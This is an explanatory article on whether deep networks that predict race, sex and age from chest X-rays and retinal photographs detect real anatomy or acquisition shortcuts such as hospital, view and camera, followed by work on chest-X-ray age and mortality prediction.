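# Race, Sex and Age Read from Medical Images: New Biology or Shortcut

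## What the images show, what the labels record and what a shortcut is

Deep neural networks are computer programs that researchers fit to large numbers of labelled examples. In medical imaging they are used mainly to find disease, but they can also predict a patient's characteristics. From 2018 onwards researchers trained networks to predict sex and age from photographs of the retina, and Gichoya, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, predicted patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays. Radiologists do not normally see race in a chest X-ray, eye doctors do not see sex in a retina, and when the results came out nobody could name the features behind the predictions. The networks may have detected differences between bodies that medicine had missed, traces of the method, place and machine used to take the image, or both. It is hard to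 judge between these explanations without knowing how the images are made.

### How the images are made

A chest X-ray, or chest radiograph, records the X-rays that pass through the chest onto a flat detector. Bone and fluid absorb more X-rays than air does, so the ribs and heart look pale and the lungs look dark. For the standard posteroanterior (PA) view, the patient stands facing the detector and the beam enters through the back, from about 1.8 metres away. Patients who cannot stand usually get an anteroposterior (AP) view. Staff bring a portable machine to the bed and slide the detector behind the patient, and the beam enters through the front. Some examinations add a side view.

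The choice of view changes the image. In intensive care, staff often take the X-ray from 40 inches away instead of 72, with the patient lying or sitting (*Reading chest radiographs in the critically ill (Part I)*). The heart sits towards the front of the chest, so in an AP view it is farther from the detector and casts a larger shadow. The shoulder blades also show over the upper lungs (*Chest Radiography Pearls in Select Adult Congenital Heart Disease*). A program could tell AP from PA images by such marks alone, and it would then also be separating sicker patients from healthier ones. In *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*, Yayan (2026) compared the two views in 112,104 images from one public collection. After adjustment for age and sex, AP images had 3.27 times the odds of being labelled with consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other matter)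 and 1.19 times the odds of being labelled with an enlarged heart. The collection doesn't record how ill the patients were, so Yayan could not separate the effect of geometry from that of illness.

Other traces come from the equipment and the software. The exposure setting controls how much radiation reaches the detector. The software then selects a range of detector readings, called the contrast window, and maps it to the shades of grey a screen can show. Radiographers place a marker in the field of view to show which side is left. Archives compress the files, and researchers crop and shrink them before training. These practices depend on the hospital or manufacturer, and they leave patterns in the image that are unrelated to the chest.

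A fundus photograph is a colour photograph of the back of the eye, taken through the pupil with a special camera. It shows the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye; the blood vessels that spread from the disc; and the darker macula, whose centre, the fovea, gives the sharpest vision. *The German National Cohort* (Roa, Beuse and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually uniform procedure. Staff at 18 centres used the same camera model in a darkened room, without drops to widen the pupil. They took one picture of each eye centred on the macula and one centred on the disc, and retook pictures that looked poor. Automatic grading still accepted only 68.2% of the images.

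Most collections are far more mixed. *Comprehensive Review of Open-Source Fundus Image Databases for Diabetic Retinopathy Diagnosis* (Conquer, Lambolais and colleagues, 2025) examined 22 public databases, which range from 28 to 88,702 images and differ in resolution, file format and colour. *Disentangling representations of retinal images with generative models* (Müller, Koch and colleagues, 2024) counted 14 classes of camera in pictures from EyePACS, a Californian screening programme. Many of the pictures lacked a strip at the top and bottom, so the researchers had to crop every image to a tight circle and mask it to a common area. Pupil size, focus, exposure, the operator's technique and early cataract also affect the image, as *Beyond Accuracy* notes. Cataract blurs the picture like a technical fault, but it is a feature of the patient's eye and becomes more common with age. Clinicians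 judge the pigment of a retina from its colour in the photograph, as *Imaging retinal melanin* describes, but a change of camera can also shift that colour.

### What the labels record

Self-reported race is the category that a patient gives or a hospital enters. Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal construct, made up of how others see a person and how the person identifies. It does not measure ancestry, because there is more genetic variation within racial groups than between them. They chose this label because discrimination depends on perceived identity and clinicians at the bedside do not have a patient's genome. Race was unknown for 15.3% of patients in MIMIC-CXR and 28.2% in CheXpert, the two large American collections behind much of this research, and the team excluded Hispanic patients because the datasets recorded them in different ways. *AI pitfalls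 and what not to do*, a review by Gichoya, Thomas and colleagues (2023), cites a count of 23 chest X-ray datasets in which most gave age and sex but only two (8.7%) gave race or ethnicity.

Recorded sex is either male or female. Papers often call it "biological sex", but in hospital collections the label is normally just the entry in the patient's record. Age is the number of years between the person's birth and the image. It is the least disputable of the three labels, though two 60-year-olds may have bodies in very different condition.

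### Training and scoring

A network passes the pixel values of an image through many layers of arithmetic. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021) describes the final steps. The second-to-last layer produces a list of numbers called features (1,024 of them in DenseNet-121, a common design), and the prediction layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score. During training, a procedure compares the score with the label and shifts every weight in the network slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this for many thousands of images.

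Training adjusts the model only to reduce its error on the labels, so the model can learn to use any feature that lowers this error, whether it is a broad ribcage, a scar, a marker in the corner of the image or a faint effect of file compression. When several features would work, training tends to favour the ones that are easiest to extract.

For a label with two values, researchers usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that, given one random person from each group, the model gives the higher score to the person who should have it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means the model separates the groups perfectly.

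The scale hides large differences near its top. Suppose the scores in both groups follow normal curves of the same width, with means d standard deviations apart. Subtract a random score in the lower group from a random score in the higher one. The result is again normal, with mean d and, because variances add, a standard deviation of √2. The AUC is the chance that this difference exceeds zero, so

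AUC = Φ(d/√2), and therefore d = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. For an AUC of 0.65, Φ⁻¹ is about 0.385 and d about 0.54. For an AUC of 0.97, Φ⁻¹ is about 1.88 and d about 2.66. If the groups are of equal size, a cut-off halfway between the means puts 61% of people in the right group in the first case and 91% in the second.

This d is a distance between scores, and no single body measurement has to differ by that much. When features vary independently within each group, their squared distances add. About 24 features that each separate the groups by only 0.54 would together reach 2.66. So a network could be right nine times in ten even if each feature it uses is too weak for anyone to notice by eye.

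An AUC also depends on the particular model and its training data. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) reports an AUC of only 0.642 for predicting sex from fundus photographs in PAPILA, a public dataset. With a far larger cohort, Roa and colleagues classified sex correctly in 84% of cases, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.92 under the normal model above. The low figure shows that one model extracted little information about sex, which doesn't establish that the retina contains little.

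The usual measure for age estimates is the mean absolute error, the average number of years by which they are too high or too low. Roa and colleagues report an error of 2.96 years for participants whose ages had a standard deviation of 12.5 years. Always guessing the average age of that group would have given an error of ten years or a little more. Among people aged 50 to 55, an error of 2.96 years would be worse than always guessing the middle of the range.

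External validation means testing a model on images from hospitals or cohorts not used in its training. Held-back images from the training hospital share that hospital's quirks, so testing on them cannot reveal that a model depends on those quirks. External validation often can, but it will miss confounds that hospitals share. For example, nearly all hospitals use portable machines for their sicker patients.

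### Routes from a trait to an image

A trait can affect the pixels of an image through the patient's body, their diseases and living conditions, the place of care, and the way staff acquire the image. All four routes are plausible for race.

Gichoya and colleagues cite evidence that Black patients have higher bone mineral density than White patients on average and lose it more slowly with age. Denser bone absorbs more X-rays, so racial category is linked through bone density to the brightness of the ribs. They also cite a higher incidence of heart disease among Black patients. Race may affect work, housing and access to treatment, which in turn contribute to heart disease and an enlarged heart. Race can also be linked to the image without any difference in the chest itself. It is associated with neighbourhood and insurance, which steer people to different hospitals, where different machines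 produce different greys. Even within one hospital, a group that more often arrives as an emergency will have more AP images.

Müller and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how differences between hospitals can create a shortcut in retinal images. Two hospitals use different makes of camera, whose images differ slightly in hue, and one hospital treats mostly Latin American patients while the other treats mostly white patients. A network can then predict ethnicity from the hue, without using any feature of the eye.

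Selection happens first, because a dataset contains only people who had an image taken. The 2023 review by Gichoya and colleagues reports that Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to undergo diagnostic imaging in the emergency department. Those who are imaged may therefore be sicker, on average, than the white patients in the same dataset, and the images may then differ between groups even if the wider populations do not.

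An anatomical signal is a feature of the patient's body that shows in the image and differs between groups, whatever the cause. An acquisition confound is a difference between groups in how, where or on what equipment staff made the images.

It is easy to see how a network could read sex from a chest X-ray. Breast tissue casts visible shadows over the lower lungs, and men have larger ribcages on average. Jones and Glocker report AUCs for sex of 0.980 in CheXpert and 0.986 in MIMIC-CXR, and this known anatomy explains much of that performance. In the same two collections, their networks separated White from non-White patients with AUCs of 0.936 and 0.951, which are not much lower, but there is no comparable known feature to explain them.

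### The hospital in the picture

The classic case of an acquisition confound comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) near Washington, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

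A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals. When each hospital was scored separately, the AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. It was 0.815 in Indiana. Much of the 0.931 evidently came from ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861.

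Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell the hospitals apart, and it correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens that radiographers use to mark left and right helped a great deal, but other parts of the image also identified the hospital. In a sample of NIH images, on average about 36 of 49 subregions were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty. Within Mount Sinai, a network also separated portable images taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The team found out only afterwards that the two units used machines of different makes, and that the archive stored the emergency images with the greys inverted, so that air looked white. Pneumonia rates also differed, at 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

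In the most informative test, the team deliberately varied the pneumonia rate in each hospital's sample. They drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate the same. When both hospitals had 5% pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When Mount Sinai had 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, the AUC rose to 0.899 on images from the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana.

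Indiana contributed only 39 images with pneumonia, so its figures are imprecise. The model trained on both hospitals still did better on Indiana's images than the models trained on one (0.725 and 0.756), though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Pooling the two hospitals' data inflated the internal score but did not clearly make the model worse at a new hospital.

### Why "biology or shortcut" is not a clean choice

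A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the available data but is not what the model was meant to learn, and it may fail to predict the label elsewhere. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists the hospital, the maker of the scanner, surgical ink on skin and chest drains as known examples from medicine. Doctors insert chest drains to treat a collapsed lung, so a model can detect collapsed lungs by detecting drains. Zech and colleagues observed that such a model might pass external validation, since drains are used everywhere, and still miss a collapsed lung in an untreated patient in the emergency department.

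Whether a feature is a shortcut depends on the task, while the distinction between anatomy and acquisition concerns where the feature came from. A breast shadow is real anatomy whatever the task, and it is a good feature for predicting sex. In a heart disease model trained on data in which more men than women had the disease, the same shadow becomes a shortcut, because its absence raises the score of a man whose heart looks normal.

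An anatomical signal does not have to be biological in origin. An enlarged heart may reflect inheritance or years of untreated high blood pressure. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) makes the same point about sex, noting that physiology, demographic differences and past inequalities in care may all help explain why a chest X-ray dataset contains more diseased men than women.

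Jones and Glocker put the matter formally. They split the image into x_Z, the features that the disease itself causes, and x_A, the features that carry information about the trait. With y as the disease label, a dataset is unbiased in their sense when

p(y | x_Z) = p(y | x_Z, x_A).

The equation means that once the disease features are known, the trait features add nothing to the prediction. It can fail because the disease is more common in one group, because one group is scanned at a later stage of the disease, or because the labels are less accurate for one group. In each case a well-trained network will use x_A, and the data alone cannot settle whether it should, because conflicting causal explanations can fit the same data equally well. Someone has to decide which causal pathways are legitimate. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) accepts that some are. Where a disease looks different in two groups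 for biological reasons, it may be right to let a model take account of the group.

A disease model can encode a trait without using it. It encodes the trait if information about it can be recovered from the model's internal features, and uses the trait if changing that information would change the model's output. A common test for encoding freezes a trained disease network and replaces its prediction layer with a new one trained to predict, say, race from the same features. Glocker and colleagues show with a toy example why success on this test does not establish use. The features of a network that sorts coloured shapes by colour may also contain enough information to sort them perfectly by shape, given different weights, although shape has no effect on the colour the network reports. They compare the test to a diagnostic test with 100% sensitivity and unknown specificity, because a negative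 result would rule out use but a positive one would not confirm it.

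## Sex and age found in retinal photographs, 2018 to 2021

Eye doctors had been examining living retinas with ophthalmoscopes since the mid-1800s, but they knew of no way to tell a man's retina from a woman's by sight. Scans had shown small average differences in thickness between the sexes, but nothing a doctor could read from a single photograph. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) wrote that predicting sex from a fundus photograph was "previously inconceivable" to people who had spent their careers looking at retinas. Age was less mysterious because the retina's vessels change over a lifetime, but doctors did not expect to measure it from a photograph.

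### The Google study

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues at Google were trying to estimate a patient's risk of heart disease without a blood test when they found that they could predict sex and age from retinal photographs. They reported the work in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017), which *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published in 2018 as *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*.

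The training images came from 284,335 people. UK Biobank, a British research cohort of volunteers aged 40 to 69, used one model of camera and supplied 96,082 images of 48,101 people, nine in ten of them white. EyePACS, which screens for diabetic eye disease with a mixture of cameras, supplied 1,682,938 images of 236,234 people, most of them Hispanic. The team tested the networks on 12,026 other UK Biobank participants and 999 other EyePACS patients. Both test sets came from programmes that had also supplied training images, so neither provided external validation, although the team called them independent.

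The network was Inception-v3, a standard design with 22 million weights. The team trained one model for sex and smoking and another for the traits measured on a scale, and averaged the outputs of ten networks fitted to the same data. The AUC was 0.97 for sex in both test sets, and 0.71 for smoking. The table gives the other results, with the error from guessing the group's average for everyone. R² is the share of the variation between people that the predictions account for.

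| Trait | Mean absolute error | Error from guessing the average | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, UK Biobank | 3.26 years | 7.06 years | 0.74 |
| Age, EyePACS | 3.42 years | 8.48 years | 0.82 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 11.35 mmHg | 14.57 mmHg | 0.36 |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 6.42 mmHg | 7.83 mmHg | 0.32 |
| Body mass index | 3.29 | 3.62 | 0.13 |
| HbA1c (long-term blood sugar) | 1.39 points | 1.67 points | 0.09 |

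The network predicted sex and age far better than the other traits. Its estimates of body mass index were only 9% better than guessing, and its estimates of systolic pressure levelled off above 150 mmHg, where they would matter most. It also predicted recorded ethnicity, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.60 in UK Biobank and 0.75 in EyePACS. EyePACS serves more than 300 clinics, so some of the agreement there could come from differences between clinics and cameras.

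The team then used a method called soft attention to try to find out which parts of the eye mattered for the predictions. The method needs a network built for the purpose, so they trained a separate, smaller one for each trait. According to the supplement by Poplin and colleagues, each network reduces an image of 587 by 587 pixels to a grid of 73 by 73 cells. It assigns each cell a weight that controls how much the cell contributes to the prediction. The weights form a heatmap when they are enlarged and laid over the photograph.

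Three ophthalmologists looked at 100 heatmaps per trait, shuffled together, without knowing which trait each belonged to. They agreed that the sex maps highlighted the optic disc in 78% of cases and the vessels in 71%. For the age maps, the figures were 33% and 95%. They ticked "nonspecific features" for half of the sex maps and 99% of the body mass index maps. These nonspecific maps were often uniform or highlighted only the round border of the picture.

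Peng (2018), in *Assessing Cardiovascular Risk Factors with Computer Vision*, wrote on Google's behalf that these maps had opened the "black box". That claim is too strong, because the maps came from small networks that were weaker than those that produced the main results and may have relied on different features.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Google did not share its network, so other groups had to train their own. In a journal letter, *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) reported a network that used only UK Biobank images and classified sex correctly in 82.9% of cases. They considered Google's finding reproduced, and their network clearly could predict sex. But if the scores follow normal curves, 82.9% accuracy corresponds to an AUC of only about 0.91, and their network made nearly twice as many mistakes as Google's.

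Korot and colleagues, a group of clinicians, built a model that predicts sex. They wrote no code, and instead uploaded 173,819 UK Biobank images to a commercial Google service that designs and tunes a network automatically. The model had an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5% on UK Biobank images taken later than the training set. Its accuracy fell to 78.6% on 252 patients of Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, who were photographed with a different camera.

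Disease seems to explain most of that fall. The model was right for 85.4% of the 144 Moorfields patients without disease at the fovea, almost as often as in UK Biobank, and for 69.4% of the 108 patients with foveal disease.

In *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021) used 135,667 photographs from the archive of the university eye clinic in Bern, without excluding any for image quality, disease or the part of the retina shown. They reached an AUC of only 0.80 for sex and an age error of 6.33 years.

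They did better with optical coherence tomography (OCT), which uses reflected light to image the retina in cross-section. The AUC for sex was 0.84 from a single slice, 0.90 from a stack of 49 slices, and 0.95 from stacks with no sign of disease. Fluid in the retina barely changed the single-slice AUC, but deposits and detachments beneath the retina lowered it to 0.73. Heatmaps of the scans mostly highlighted the choroid, a layer of blood vessels behind the retina. OCT shows this layer in depth, so the higher scores may come partly from information that a photograph lacks.

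In Singapore, Betzler, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning*, used 172,170 photographs of 9,956 Chinese, Malay and Indian adults aged 40 or over. The AUC for predicting sex was 0.87 for single images and 0.94 when they combined all of a person's images. Among people under 65, the AUC was 0.91 for photographs centred on the optic disc, 0.89 for those centred on the macula and 0.85 for the periphery. With disc-centred images, it was 0.91 for the Malay and Chinese groups and 0.88 for the Indian group. All the test images came from the same study as the training images.

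The smallest successful study was also one of the most accurate. Gerrits, Elen and colleagues (2020), in *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors*, used four photographs from each of 3,000 participants in the Qatar Biobank. By combining the four photographs, they predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 and age with an error of 2.78 years.

Newer networks have not exceeded Google's figure for sex. In 2026, Roa and colleagues obtained a best AUC of 0.92 from the German National Cohort. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) trained on 2,071 images of patients with diabetic eye disease and reached an AUC of 0.72 to 0.75. Age estimates have improved somewhat. In *Deep learning aging marker from retinal images*, Trofimova, Böttger and colleagues (2026) started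 from a network already trained on retinal images and reached an error of 2.85 years in UK Biobank. In the Dutch Rotterdam Study, which supplied no training images, the error was 3.35 years, and the model underestimated age by almost two years on average.

| Study | Training images | People | AUC for sex | Age error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poplin and colleagues | 1,779,020 | British volunteers, American diabetic patients | 0.97 | 3.26 and 3.42 |
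| Korot and colleagues | 173,819 | British volunteers | 0.93 | none given |
| Betzler and colleagues | 137,511 | Singapore residents | 0.87 per image, 0.94 per person | none given |
| Roa and colleagues | about 110,000 | German residents | 0.90 to 0.92 | 2.96 to 3.18 |
| Munk and colleagues | 102,720 | Swiss eye patients | 0.80 | 6.33 |
| Gerrits and colleagues | under 10,000 | Qatar Biobank participants | 0.96 per image, 0.97 per person | 3.21 per image, 2.78 per person |
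| Delavari and colleagues | 2,071 | American diabetic patients | 0.72 to 0.75 | none given |

### Why the figures differ

Models trained on only two or three thousand images performed poorly, with AUCs between 0.60 and 0.73 in the earlier attempts listed by Delavari and colleagues. Above that size, AUC had little relation to the number of training images. The Bern, Singapore and German groups each trained on 100,000 to 140,000 images and reached AUCs of 0.80 to 0.92 for single images. The Qatar group trained on less than a tenth as many and reached 0.96.

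The design of the network matters even less. Roa and colleagues trained seven designs on the same photographs, and the AUCs for sex all fell between 0.90 and 0.92. Inception-v3, the design Google had used, reached 0.912. Google's lead may come from using some sixteen times as many images or from averaging ten networks, but nobody has separated the two effects.

Uniform photography probably helped the model in Qatar, where all the images came from one site and one type of camera, with few operators and a fairly homogeneous population. Gerrits and colleagues expected their model to transfer less well to other populations than Google's, and they did not test it elsewhere.

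Selection by image quality also raises the published scores. Korot and colleagues removed 714 of their UK Biobank test images (35.7%) because specialists judged them ungradable. The model was still right on 77.0% of those images, and including them would have lowered its overall accuracy from 86.5% to about 83%. Roa and colleagues also trained and tested only on images that software had graded as good.

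In Bern, some photographs missed the relevant parts of the eye, which partly explains the lower accuracy. Munk and colleagues checked 260 predictions by hand. The model was right in 145 of 206 cases (70%) where the disc and macula were visible, and in 25 of 54 where they were not, which is no better than guessing. Because accuracy was only 70% even with the landmarks visible, missing landmarks cannot account for most of the gap between Bern and the volunteer cohorts. Eye disease is a likelier cause, given the Moorfields result. Age also contributes, because sex prediction was less accurate in older people and UK Biobank recruited nobody over 69. In Bern accuracy fell above the age of 60, and in Singapore the AUC per person fell from 0.96 in the younger group to 0.90 in the older.

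Bern's age error is large because its patients varied much more in age. The test patients' ages had a standard deviation of 21 years, so guessing the average would have missed by roughly 17 years. The network's error of 6.33 years is about 37% of that, while Google's error of 3.26 years in UK Biobank is 46% of the error from guessing there. By this measure, the Bern model extracted more information about age from unsorted hospital images than Google's did from images of healthy volunteers.

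None of these differences suggests that the networks were recognising hospitals or cameras when they predicted sex. Men and women in Qatar were photographed in the same building with the same type of camera, whereas in the pneumonia data of Zech and colleagues, the hospital itself predicted the label. A subtler acquisition confound remains possible. Dieck and colleagues mention a "whimsical" suggestion that the network was detecting traces of mascara or eyelashes, which none of these studies tested directly. The Moorfields result counts against it to some extent, because accuracy dropped sharply in patients with foveal disease, which would not remove traces of make-up.

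### Where the evidence lies, and what it is

Dieck and colleagues looked for the relevant regions by sliding a grey square across each photograph and recording how much the network's score changed at each position. Unlike Google's heatmaps, this tests the actual network, but a photograph with a grey square in it is unlike anything in the training data. Covering the area around the disc had a strong effect in 80% of the 120 photographs, and the centre of the macula stood out in about half.

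Other evidence points to both places. Betzler and colleagues found 649 photographs in their test set that did not show the disc, and the AUC on these was only 0.69. They also cite *Effects of Hypertension, Diabetes, and Smoking on Age and Sex Prediction* (Kim, Noh and colleagues, 2020), in which digitally erasing either the fovea or the vessels made sex prediction worse. Korot and colleagues inferred from the Moorfields patients that the fovea was important, but their heatmaps highlighted the disc and the large vessels. The disc seems to carry much of the signal but not to be essential.

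Patch-based networks give a more exact map. In an ordinary network the output can depend on any combination of pixels, and a heatmap only approximates what happened. A BagNet scores small patches of the image separately and averages the scores:

image score = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N) / N,

where e₁ is the evidence from the first patch and N is the number of patches. In *This actually looks like that* (2024), which describes a BagNet for OCT scans, each patch is 33 pixels wide. The map of patch scores shows exactly how much each place contributed. The design also limits what the network can use. If no patch contains both the disc and the fovea, the network cannot measure the distance between them. It has to rely on local features, such as texture or the width of a vessel, and on how much of the picture shows them.

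In 2021, Ilanchezian and colleagues trained a BagNet to predict sex from fundus photographs. *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023) reports that the optic disc mostly provided evidence for "male" and the macula mostly for "female". Delavari and colleagues later saw a similar division in heatmaps of diabetic eyes, but caution that such maps don't show which feature or lesion a model uses.

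A bright spot over the optic disc on the map could reflect the disc's size, outline, colour, central hollow or the vessels leaving it at various angles. The disc is also the brightest part of the photograph, so its appearance depends on exposure as well as anatomy, and the map cannot separate the two.

Dieck and colleagues tried to identify which features differed between men and women in the regions the network relied on. They suspected the size or shape of the disc and fovea, or the distance between them, and drew boxes around both structures in 15,000 photographs. The measurements from the boxes overlapped heavily between the sexes. They noticed a difference in the angles between the vessels that leave the disc only after looking through hundreds of confidently classified images. They concluded that the network must also be using features that remained unknown. Researchers have since measured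 several sex differences, including the vessel angles.

The researchers also tested a genetic explanation. In most women, each cell switches off one of its two X chromosomes, which makes the tissue a patchwork, and the network might have detected this pattern in the retina. Women with Turner syndrome have a single X chromosome, so their tissue lacks this patchwork. The network still classified 33 of 36 photographs from people with the syndrome as female, so it could classify a retina as female without the pattern.

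Highlighted patches are easier to check when a model is detecting a disease. Djoumessi, Ilanchezian and colleagues (2023) trained a BagNet to detect diabetic retinopathy, and it highlighted small retinal lesions that doctors already associate with the disease. Doctors have no comparable list of signs for sex. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* still describes the specific features behind predictions of sex as elusive, even with heatmaps.

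### Predictions that run through age and sex

Because a network can predict age and sex so well, it may appear to predict anything that varies with them. Gerrits and colleagues examined this possibility in the Qatar data. Their networks reached an R² of 0.54 for testosterone, 0.43 for relative fat mass, 0.40 for systolic blood pressure and 0.34 for HbA1c. But men have far more testosterone than women, so a network that recognises sex can predict testosterone well by giving every man a high value and every woman a low one.

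The researchers therefore trained new networks on women only and on men only. The R² for testosterone fell to 0.03 and 0.04. A network trained on a random half of the data, with both sexes included, still reached 0.48, so the smaller training sets did not cause the drop. The original testosterone network had been predicting sex. Age predictions remained accurate in the same test, with an R² of 0.89 in women and 0.86 in men.

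Predictions of fat mass also depended heavily on sex, with an R² of 0.23 in women and 0.07 in men, against 0.40 for the mixed half. The pattern was less clear for systolic blood pressure, where R² was 0.44 in women and 0.19 in men, against 0.29 for the mixed half.

Gerrits and colleagues also predicted each trait with a linear formula that used only age and sex. The formula was more accurate than the network for testosterone and fat mass, but less accurate for blood pressure and HbA1c. The researchers concluded that the retina holds some information about blood pressure and HbA1c that is independent of age and sex. That is plausible, but a linear formula misses any nonlinear effect of age. When the researchers scored the original network within narrow age groups, its R² for systolic pressure was between 0.23 and 0.30 in the three younger groups and 0.04 in people over 50.

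The same doubt applies to Google's prediction of heart disease. The network of Poplin and colleagues used only the retinal photograph to predict heart attacks and other major cardiac events within five years. Its AUC was 0.70, in a test set where only 105 patients had such an event. Age alone gave an AUC of 0.66. Age, sex, smoking, body mass index and systolic blood pressure together gave 0.72, and adding the network's output raised this to 0.73, a gain well within the margin of error.

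## Age estimated from chest X-rays as a predictor of death, from 2019

Age alone predicted heart attacks almost as well as Google's retinal network did, so any image that reveals a person's age will predict death to some extent. From 2019 onwards, researchers asked whether a chest X-ray reveals more than age. If 65-year-olds whose X-rays look like those of 75-year-olds tend to die sooner than other 65-year-olds, X-rays contain information about health beyond a person's age. Researchers could test this with two American cancer screening trials, which had X-rayed tens of thousands of volunteers and then recorded who died.

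### Training on age and training on death

Researchers have used two designs. Some train a network to estimate a patient's age, subtract the true age from the estimate, and test whether the difference, called the age gap, predicts death or disease. Others train the network on survival records and express its output in years, partly because patients understand an age more easily than a probability. Papers call both results "biological age", but an estimate of 70 from a network trained on age means that the X-ray resembles those of 70-year-olds, while the same estimate from a network trained on survival means that the person's risk of dying is similar to a 70-year-old's.

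A network that estimated everyone's age perfectly would add nothing to the date of birth, because the gap between estimated and actual age would be zero for every patient. Only the errors can carry information about health, yet training the network to predict age reduces them. The errors also contain noise, so a less accurate network isn't necessarily a better guide to health.

One Korean model comes close to this limit. Chang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Biological Age from Automated Chest Radiography–based Organ Quantifications*, combined clinical variables with five measurements from the X-ray: lung area, probability of emphysema, aortic diameter, heart area and bone density. In 257,004 adults, the resulting estimate accounted for 99.1% of the variation in men's ages and 98.1% in women's. The fit may be so close because they combined the measurements using the Klemera–Doubal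 method, which usually takes true age as an input. They scored predictions of death with the C-index, the chance that a model assigns the higher risk to whichever of two people dies first. The estimate scored 0.769 in men and 0.767 in women, compared with 0.768 and 0.761 for true age alone.

Epigenetic clocks, which estimate age from chemical marks on DNA, show a similar pattern. Chandra, Short and colleagues (2025), in *Deep learning chest X-ray age, epigenetic aging clocks*, examined two of them in 1,294 Americans. The Horvath clock, trained on true age, had a correlation of 0.95 with it, but its gap had no clear association with calcium in the heart's arteries, lung function or frailty. The gap of a later clock, which draws on marks linked to abnormal blood tests, was associated with all three.

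### Networks trained on survival

In *Deep Learning to Assess Long-term Mortality From Chest Radiographs* (2019), Lu, Ivanov and colleagues trained a network called CXR-Risk on 85,748 X-rays from the Prostate, Lung, Colorectal and Ovarian Cancer Screening Trial (PLCO). The trial enrolled people aged 55 to 74 who had no symptoms and followed them for about 12 years. During training, the network received only the image and whether the person had died. Its output is a probability of death, not an age. The team tested it on 10,464 other PLCO participants and, as external validation, on 5,493 heavy smokers of the same ages in the National Lung Screening Trial (NLST), who were followed for about six years.

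The team sorted people into five risk groups and compared each group's death rate with that of the lowest-risk group. This comparison gives a hazard ratio, where 2 means that people in a group die at twice the rate of those in the lowest-risk group. The adjusted ratios account for ten risk factors, including age, sex, smoking, diabetes and earlier heart attacks. They also account for nine findings that radiologists had noted on the same X-rays, such as lung nodules, emphysema and an enlarged heart.

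| Risk group | PLCO: died | PLCO: ratio | PLCO: adjusted ratio | NLST: died | NLST: ratio | NLST: adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 3.8% | 1 | 1 | 2.7% | 1 | 1 |
| Low | 7.8% | 2.0 | 1.4 | 3.8% | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Moderate | 12.7% | 3.3 | 1.7 | 6.7% | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| High | 24.9% | 7.0 | 2.6 | 9.8% | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Very high | 53.0% | 18.3 | 4.8 | 33.9% | 15.2 | 7.0 |

In PLCO, adjustment reduced the ratio for the highest group from 18.3 to 4.8. A short questionnaire would also supply much of the information the network had extracted. The adjusted ratio was still large compared with that for diabetes, which was only 1.7.

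Adding CXR-Risk to the ten risk factors improved prediction of death only modestly across each whole cohort, raising the AUC from 0.76 to 0.78 in PLCO and from 0.68 to 0.72 in NLST. A large hazard ratio can accompany a small gain in AUC when few people are in the extreme group, and the highest CXR-Risk group had only 472 people in PLCO and 180 in NLST.

Some of the remaining association may be due to coarse adjustment for smoking, which Lu and colleagues recorded only as current, former or never. Lung damage on an X-ray can reflect how much a person smoked, so the network's output could still contain information about smoking after the adjustment. The causes of death in PLCO are consistent with this. The adjusted ratio for the highest group was 27.5 for death from respiratory disease and 11.1 for lung cancer, compared with 3.6 for cardiovascular disease. In NLST the cardiovascular ratio was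 47.8, but there were so few deaths that its confidence interval ran from 6.1 to 375.

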